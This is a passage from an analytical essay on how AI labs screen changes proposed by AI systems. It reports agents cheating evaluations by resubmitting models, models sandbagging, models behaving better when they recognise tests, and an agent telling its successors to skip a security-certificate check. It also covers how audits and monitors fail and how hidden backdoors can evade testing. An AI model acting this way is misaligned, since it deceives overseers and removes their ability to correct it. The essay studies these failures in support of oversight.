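Some agents tried to exploit chance by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Each agent had to describe its method before training, and AI monitors checked the code for forbidden shortcuts and differences from the description. Another monitor later searched the full records, including the agents' written reasoning. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, 26 of which were resubmissions of this kind. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure may be a poor guide to agents that do.

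Their check for side effects was much weaker than the test of the faults themselves. It covered general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and it rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these lay wholly below the original model's. With a few hundred questions per test, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. The best method's instruction-following score fell for all ten faults, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them, and the check passed it every time. Chance could explain any one of these drops, but it is unlikely to explain all ten.

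Developers need longer tests to notice smaller losses. The smallest drop that such a rule can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop of 3 points instead of 12 takes 16 times as many questions, or 3,200 instead of 200. Otherwise small losses accumulate. If a company adopts ten changes that each lower its model's score by 3 points, the model ends up 30 points worse, even though no comparison with the previous version detected a loss. Also comparing each trial version with a much older one would reveal the accumulated loss, just as occasional longer tests can reveal that a bounded score is misleading.

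Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to self-improvement. They had Claude Sonnet 5 propose training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of data over about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65 per cent on Petri's audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the model's score on this same audit, so the 65 per cent doesn't show how the model would do on an unseen test.

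All of these trials began with a fault that people already knew how to measure. If a failure is new, or too rare to have its own test, the agents have nothing to improve and the gate has nothing to compare. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would last through long training on other tasks, which a company would do next with a real model.

### Searching for faults that nobody has named

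When developers don't know what a change might have done, they can have people or AI agents investigate the changed model without a fixed list of tests. Researchers assess such an *audit* by planting a fault in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim related to reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim.

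AI agents have since played the same game. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), interpretability tools, which examine the numbers inside a network, and a tool for searching the training data mattered most for finding the aim. A company screening changes to its own model can use both, which gives it a considerable advantage over an outside auditor.

Anthropic tested its own audit on five models, three of which it had made into saboteurs. A human auditor working with AI tools put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for the two harmless models. The AI auditor working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the test shows that the audit can catch open sabotage but gives little evidence that it can catch anything subtler.

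Concealment makes an audit much harder. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models. It missed one of them and wrongly flagged all three harmless models, so it classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

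The extra training was more useful for countering sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, both sandbagging models performed at their full ability. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement was not a reliable sign of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure what a changed model can do may not need to know whether it was hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that models which had learned to sandbag in some other way might not respond so easily. They had also trained these models specifically to deceive the auditors, which may have made the auditors' task harder than an accidental fault would.

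*AuditBench* tests audits on a larger scale, using 56 models that were each given one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit it. Several of these behaviours would matter directly for self-improvement, such as leaving weaknesses in any reward rule the model writes or inventing citations on AI safety. An AI investigator, running on one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best tool, which sends the model a wide variety of texts to complete, this rose to 58 per cent.

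The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. A company can't know in advance which group an accidental fault would resemble. The investigator also knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so these figures don't show how often it would raise a false alarm about a harmless change. A company would need to know that before letting such an investigator reject anything.

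### Behaviour that tests do not bring out

A test can show only what the model does during the test. If developers ask a changed model 10,000 questions and none of the answers is harmful, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that answers a million questions a day could still give up to 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble real use. If a behaviour depends on a condition that never arises in the test, the test cannot detect it.

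One of the planted behaviours in *AuditBench* has such a condition. The model gives only favourable feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by ordinary questioning, since it would have had to pose as an Anthropic employee. It found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 when it used a tool that got the model to write the user's side of the conversation. The model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training had contained many such people, so the investigator knew what to try. Training may thus leave traces of a condition that no tester would have guessed.

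A behaviour that somebody has hidden deliberately may leave no trace that tests can find. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can give it a hidden behaviour that no practical amount of testing would reveal. The theorem concerns what a skilled adversary could do and is not evidence that ordinary training produces faults of this kind.

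A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can already behave differently when they are being evaluated. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes recognised tests of covert misbehaviour and misbehaved less often in those cases.

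Developers may adopt a change that improves only the model's ability to recognise tests. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, the developers measure a misbehaviour rate of 8 per cent. After a change that lets it recognise 80 per cent, they measure 2 per cent. They adopt the change because misbehaviour seems to have fallen by three-quarters, although the model behaves as before in real use. Even if nobody intends it, selecting the changes that score best will favour changes like this, just as selecting the changes that reviewers approve favours faults they don't notice.

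Developers can try to separately measure how well a model recognises tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that made the model more likely to recognise a test. But they had to rely on signs of recognition, such as a remark in the model's answer or in the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

Written reasoning is useful to a reviewer because it may mention the test, or a plan to get around it, when the final answer does not, but reviewers can't always rely on it. OpenAI found in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, is harder to monitor. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models to underperform directly, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. They chose this design to prepare for future systems and thought it was probably too pessimistic about 2025 models.

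### How far developers can look inside

If a model's behaviour and its written reasoning can both mislead, developers may want to examine the network directly. *Interpretability* research tries to explain what the numbers inside a network represent. If it succeeded, the AI would no longer be a black box, which would weaken the premise of the dispute.

*AuditBench* compared five such tools with methods that use only questions and answers. On one group of models, the tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. The benefit therefore depended on how a fault had arisen, which a developer looking for an unknown fault doesn't know. None of the tools did as well overall as the best question-and-answer methods.

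In one successful case, the investigator used a *sparse autoencoder*, which separates a network's activations into features that people can often label. The model had a hidden hostility to AI regulation, which the investigator noticed in only 1 of 16 runs without the autoencoder. With the autoencoder, it found several features related to regulation and to criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the hostility in 8 of 16 runs. But two of the methods that only send text to the model identified it in 15 of 16 runs.

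In another case, a sparse autoencoder found evidence that the investigator failed to use. The model had learned to write programs that give the expected answers to known tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder turned up features about the inputs and outputs of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between what tools reveal and what agents do with it may narrow as agents improve.

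Tools can also mislead. One of them altered the activations to try to make the model more honest. Models then often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. In the sandbagging game, simple detectors trained to recognise deception in a network's activations were right about one of the sandbagging models and looked more promising than questioning. But they also gave false alarms about harmless models with odd habits of speech, and the auditors found it hard to decide when to trust the detectors.

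Screening may be easier for interpretability than these audits, because developers can compare the new model with the old one and need to explain only what the change did, not the whole network. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a study by Julian Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject. The agent identified the subject much more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

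The reviewer with 50,000 training examples already knows what subject they cover, but she could use such a comparison to look for effects outside that subject. If training on worked physics examples changed how the network processed questions about its own mistakes, she would have a reason to test the network on those questions before adopting the data. The method works best after narrow training, because narrow training tends to change a small and readable part of what the network represents. Gradual changes from long training on many kinds of task may be more widespread and harder to read.

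## Whether developers still read the changes, and proposals to make them

In 2011, Karnofsky bet that developers would consider each improvement their AI suggested, while Tallinn expected competition to rush them. AI systems now write most of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so we can compare both forecasts with what happened.

### What the companies report

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged into its shared code base in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. These are the companies' own figures, and they measure who typed the code, not who made the decisions. Code counts as written by AI even if an engineer specified the function exactly and then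 read every line.

Another of Anthropic's figures is more relevant to decisions. The company estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Claude counts as at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. By definition, a person approves everything that Claude leads, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that the approver doesn't have to understand it.

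According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), OpenAI found that over half of its successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. So people are still following the longer tasks, but the figure doesn't show whether they intervened because they read the code and found a mistake or only because the program crashed. If the rate falls, agents may have improved or people may be paying less attention.

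Some employees at AI companies say they read less code than they used to. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. In July 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said that automatic reviews check the work at Anthropic and people step in only for exceptions. These are remarks by individuals, and their colleagues may be more careful.

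Karnofsky was right that developers would use a budding AI on their own project. It is less clear whether they still consider each suggestion. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in a race has a strong reason to relieve that bottleneck, as Tallinn would have expected.

### How fast the work is going

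*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent inside Anthropic between August and October. METR's staff studied the scores of unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed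 perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called this estimate very uncertain.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself named several weaknesses in its estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

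Other critics objected to what METR could not publish. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity on Hyperdimensional, cites David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind among the sceptics. The sceptics complained of a lack of rigour, due largely to the redactions, or argued that spending on computing power was driving Anthropic's progress. Ball adds that METR ruled out only the computing power used for training, while companies have also enormously expanded what they use to run finished models. That is a fair point about the cause, but AI is still part of the explanation, because running more copies of Claude to write code and design experiments is one way of using AI to build AI.

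Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Competition thus limits what outsiders can learn about screening, as well as the time insiders have for it.

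The company's own reports may also lag behind events. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version of the same document that the speed-up had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule requiring a company to slow down at some threshold is of little use if the company notices months late that it has crossed it.

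METR's most reassuring finding for reviewers is that Anthropic's research was speeding up mainly because AI assisted people, not because it worked alone. But the amount of code reviewers have to read may grow faster than the progress it supports. In July, METR (2026) listed reasons why more code need not mean more research. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same job. It may also speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than twentyfold. That code is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much as ordinary code, and nobody would have written it before, but reviewers still have to read it or decide not to.

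### What happens to reviews when there is more code

Outsiders cannot see how carefully a company's engineers read code changes, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They compared the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Their sample covered 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. By the end, at least 17 per cent of the changes showed traces of AI use, and the median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code than in early 2024.

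Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no detected AI use, much as in 2024. The rate for changes with AI use was typically 8 points lower, but this gap vanished when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. But people reviewed fewer than 30 per cent of the changes from a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit 300 or more changes in a quarter, compared with about half in 2024. In projects that were active throughout, the figure for these accounts was 40 per cent.

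By June 2026, the number of comments from human reviewers per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers are paying less attention.

Fewer comments per line need not mean worse review, though. If contributors submit 2.83 times as much code and reviewers write exactly as many comments as before, the rate falls to

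1 / 2.83 ≈ 35%

of its old level. This is only a rough comparison, because 183 per cent is the increase for the median contributor and not for all code together. Still, it is close to the measured fall, so reviewers may be doing as much work as ever and spreading it over more lines. Whether that matters depends on the lines. If an AI takes ten lines to do what a person would do in five, the extra five may need no comment at all. An automatic reviewer may also have removed small faults before any person looked. And the rate fell for changes with no sign of AI too, which could reflect hidden AI use or a general change in habits.

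*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) offers other evidence against alarm. It found that merge rates had held steady, as had the rates at which developers reverted changes, or undid them after merging. If reviewers were letting through much more bad code, one would expect more reverts.

Steady revert rates are reassuring about ordinary bugs, which developers tend to notice. They are weaker evidence about unsafe changes, because developers undo only what they notice. Nobody would have reverted the five updates that each raised a program's bounded score while halving its real ability. Participation in review also seems to matter, since it predicted how many defects appeared after release in a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, which Bodkin and colleagues cite.

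### Reading summaries instead

At some volume, people can no longer read even the important changes. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how far away that point is by comparing 10,000 AI researchers with 1,000 human readers:

- Each AI agent produces about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so 10,000 agents produce about 10 million a second, or roughly 10¹² a day.
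- Each person reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, so 1,000 people read about 600 million words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day.

The agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. If computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio will pass a million in four years. People will then depend on summaries, which will have to leave out more and more. Even at the starting ratio, a 300-word page has to summarize about 3 million tokens.

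The estimate counts everything the agents write, including dead ends and rough reasoning, but reviewers may not need to read all of that, just as nobody reads a human colleague's every thought. If only one token in 10,000 ended up in a proposed change, the 1,000 readers could just keep up by doing nothing else. Four years later, they could read only about one proposed change in a hundred. Lermen's argument therefore still holds, but reviewers would fall behind later than if they had to read everything.

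A summary is useful only if its author knows which details matter. The change made by the agent that told its successors to skip a check on security certificates could truthfully have been summarized as "Revised the standing instructions to reduce failed connections", and few reviewers would have asked to see more. Google DeepMind has proposed a hierarchy in which cheap AI monitors pass doubtful cases up to more capable ones. This helps when a monitor is unsure, but a monitor that confidently misses a fault won't pass the case up.

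Lermen sees this as circular, because developers need a trustworthy AI to summarise the work of other AIs, and making AI trustworthy is one of the research's goals. People also tend to stop checking a process that has been right the first few times. The written reasoning that many monitors rely on may also disappear, because an AI researcher looking for efficiency might adopt a design that reasons without readable text.

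Developers can still check the summaries by comparing a sample of them with the full record, and by planting faults to see whether the summaries mention them. But someone has to read the full records and know enough to recognise what a summary left out.

### Going no faster than people can understand

Most of the dispute about screening is over how many unsafe changes reviewers would catch. Some researchers ask instead whether the company's staff understand what they are building. They think development should go no faster than that understanding.

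In 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, called for a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could technically comply by having an engineer click "approve" a hundred times a day. Bodkin and colleagues argue that such approval is meaningless. This seems right, because an engineer who would give the same answer whatever the change contained is not screening the changes.

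Understanding why a change should work also protects developers in ways that tests can't. Tests cover only what somebody thought to measure, but an engineer who understands the change may notice that it is working for the wrong reason. She can also trace a fault to its source when something goes wrong. This matters most once a flaw has entered a trained model, because removing it may require retraining the model.

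Another advantage is that understanding is fairly easy to test. An examiner can find out in an hour or so whether the people who approved a change can explain it, but nobody can be sure from inspecting the change that it is safe. Most other measures of automated research give no clear point at which to stop. If Claude leads 26 per cent of the work this year and 50 per cent next year, the company can't tell from either number whether it has gone too far. It would have a much clearer warning if the people who approved last month's change to the training process couldn't explain it.

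Finally, the loss of understanding may be hard to reverse. Engineers who learn with an AI's help seem to learn less, as Shen and Tamkin found, and those who understood the older systems eventually leave. A company that slows down can speed up again, but if its staff no longer understood its systems, they would have to ask the AI to explain them and would be poorly placed to judge the explanation.

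This seems to be the strongest reply to both sides of the dispute. Reviewers who can screen well depend on understanding that is worth preserving, and if reviewers can't screen well, a company has even more reason not to add changes faster than it can investigate them. But the argument doesn't establish that understanding is enough. Every engineer at the company might understand the ten lines of the grading rule and still be wrong about the network it produces.

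Other proposals would slow development more directly. Bodkin and colleagues mention one by Lifland and colleagues that would cap the computing power used for capabilities research and impose a delay before a new model may work on AI research. These limits are simpler to enforce, but they also hold back well-understood work.

### Examining the people behind a change

Bodkin and colleagues want to turn the argument into a procedure, the *comprehension audit*. Where an ordinary audit examines the work, a comprehension audit examines the people responsible for it. It would go as follows:

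1. Independent auditors spend time inside the company learning its methods, and then follow its code, experiments and planned releases.
2. They choose a "contribution", a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new dataset, a change to training or the conclusion of an experiment. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review. The team does not know while they prepare.
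3. At short notice, the people responsible sit an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. They explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use an AI to bring up files but not to produce answers, and they must say if they learned something only after the work was finished.
4. The auditors award a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person in the room must be able to answer. A single critical gap is enough for a failure.
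5. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team has closed the gap. If failures recur, the unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

The team can appeal, and a failure must not count against anyone in a performance review. Bodkin and colleagues want no one blamed, so that people admit what they don't know.

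The auditors do not expect the same depth everywhere. Applied to the rule that gives points for citations, the three tiers of understanding would look something like this:

| Tier | What it covers | What the team would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, process | How the ten lines compute a score, and why citations earn points |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | How the trial models scored, and any odd results |
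| Limited | The inside of the model, root causes of its behaviour | Nothing beyond what the field already knows |

The last tier makes the audits feasible, since nobody could pass if the auditors asked why a neural network behaves as it does. But it also leaves a large gap, because a team could give excellent answers about the grading rule, pass, and release a model that invents its sources under conditions nobody tried. Bodkin and colleagues state that errors of scientific judgement are not failures of comprehension. In one of their two hypothetical cases, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands what it left undone.

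Random audits can show with little effort that a company's engineers generally no longer understand the changes, but they are a poor way to find a particular bad change. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If 5 per cent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. If engineers understood all but one of 1,000 contributions, 17 random audits would have a 1.7 per cent chance of including that one.

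Auditing everything would take a lot of work. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the company's staff. That is roughly 45 auditor-hours per audit, so 1,000 audits would keep 25 auditors busy for a year. The larger burden is indirect, because engineers who might be examined on any of their work must take the time to understand all of it. That is the purpose of the scheme, but it would put a company at a disadvantage to competitors that skip it.

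No leading company has tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same grade or how easily a team could cram for one. Auditors whom a company admits voluntarily may also hesitate to fail it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees', but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection against competitive pressure would be an outside requirement on every company.

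### Working together and limiting what the AI may propose

Two other proposals try to keep the work within human reach from the start, so that there is less for an auditor to find.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people. They propose to measure how well an AI collaborates on each stage of research, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and then train it on those skills, much as companies have trained models to write code. People would take part at every step and learn as they went. A reviewer who had helped design the grading rule would be much better placed to review it than one who first saw it in a queue.

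Weston and Foerster argue that collaboration between people and AI is faster and safer than letting AI improve itself alone. The claim about speed was plausible in 2025, because AI systems were still poor at much of research, and it is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic gains mainly from AI assistance. But Weston and Foerster expect AI to surpass people in more and more areas. When an AI working alone becomes faster than one that stops to explain itself, speed will be a reason to leave people out, and safety will be the only remaining reason to include them. They also expect a successful collaboration to end in a system that can improve itself.

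The proposal is a position paper and contains no experiments. Weston and Foerster want people and AI to design benchmarks jointly. This fits poorly with what trials have shown about testing, because a proposer that helps write the tests will already have seen them. Developers would need to keep some tests out of the collaboration.

The second proposal is to restrict what an AI may suggest. AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing matrices into tiles shows why this can work. The reviewer didn't need to trust AlphaEvolve, because a bad rule could only waste time.

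In *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, Soni (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent that can revise its own rules of conduct. The agent may propose changes to those rules but not to the machinery that judges the proposals. The system automatically adopts changes that make the rules stricter, but a person must approve any that loosen them. The system discards any proposal that does not include a prediction of its effects. Developers write the acceptance tests for each new capability before they build it, so that nobody can fit the tests to the result.

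This reserves human attention for the changes that grant the agent more freedom. Soni also checked the central rule, that the agent cannot act without permission, in all 291 states that a simplified model of the system can reach. To test the checker, he deliberately broke the model, and the checker detected the fault. However, all of this is Soni's account of his own system, and a simplified model can omit whatever causes problems in the real one.

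Stricter rules can also make an agent less safe. For example, a new rule against sending messages outside the company might stop the agent from reporting a break-in. An agent that can tighten its rules without approval may grow steadily less useful, until people approve looser rules in bulk to get any work out of it.

The main drawback of the limits is that they exclude some useful improvements. An AI that may only adjust tile sizes and add prohibitions cannot suggest a better way to train its successor. The strict reviewer lost improvements in much the same way when she refused any change whose effects she could not foresee, but a fixed limit at least doesn't depend on her recognising when she is confused.

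### The case against treating all such use as dangerous

Ball thinks much of the alarm over AI in AI research confuses *weak recursion* with *strong recursion*. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make better iron, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

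He accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic, but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people did most of the specifying. He fears that policies aimed at strong recursion will end up restricting ordinary uses of AI and harm medicine, economic growth and national security. Such policies could also make AI less safe, because every leading company relies on AI to monitor its agents, defend its computers and do alignment research.

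A serious objection to any blanket limit is that it would block useful changes along with riskier ones. A ban on AI-written code, for example, would have stopped the faster matrix routine, which developers can check thoroughly. It would also have ruled out the experiments in which Claude agents found training methods that reduced known faults in other models.

The comparison with iron is weaker for screening, because iron tools do not recommend the next alloy. An AI can shape its successor through its suggestions, even if people set every goal and sign every approval, so reviewers have to ask whether those suggestions suit the AI's own training. Weak recursion may therefore become stronger without anyone deciding to hand over control, as the people in charge come to understand less of what they approve.

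Ball writes that people must remain in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact", and he supports laws to ensure this, as well as embedded evaluators and audits of companies' safety practices. He doesn't say how an outsider would tell whether that control is real. Anthropic's definition of work that Claude "leads" doesn't distinguish between an engineer who studied a change for a week and one who approved it without reading it. Questioning an engineer about the change for an hour would probably show whether they had studied it.
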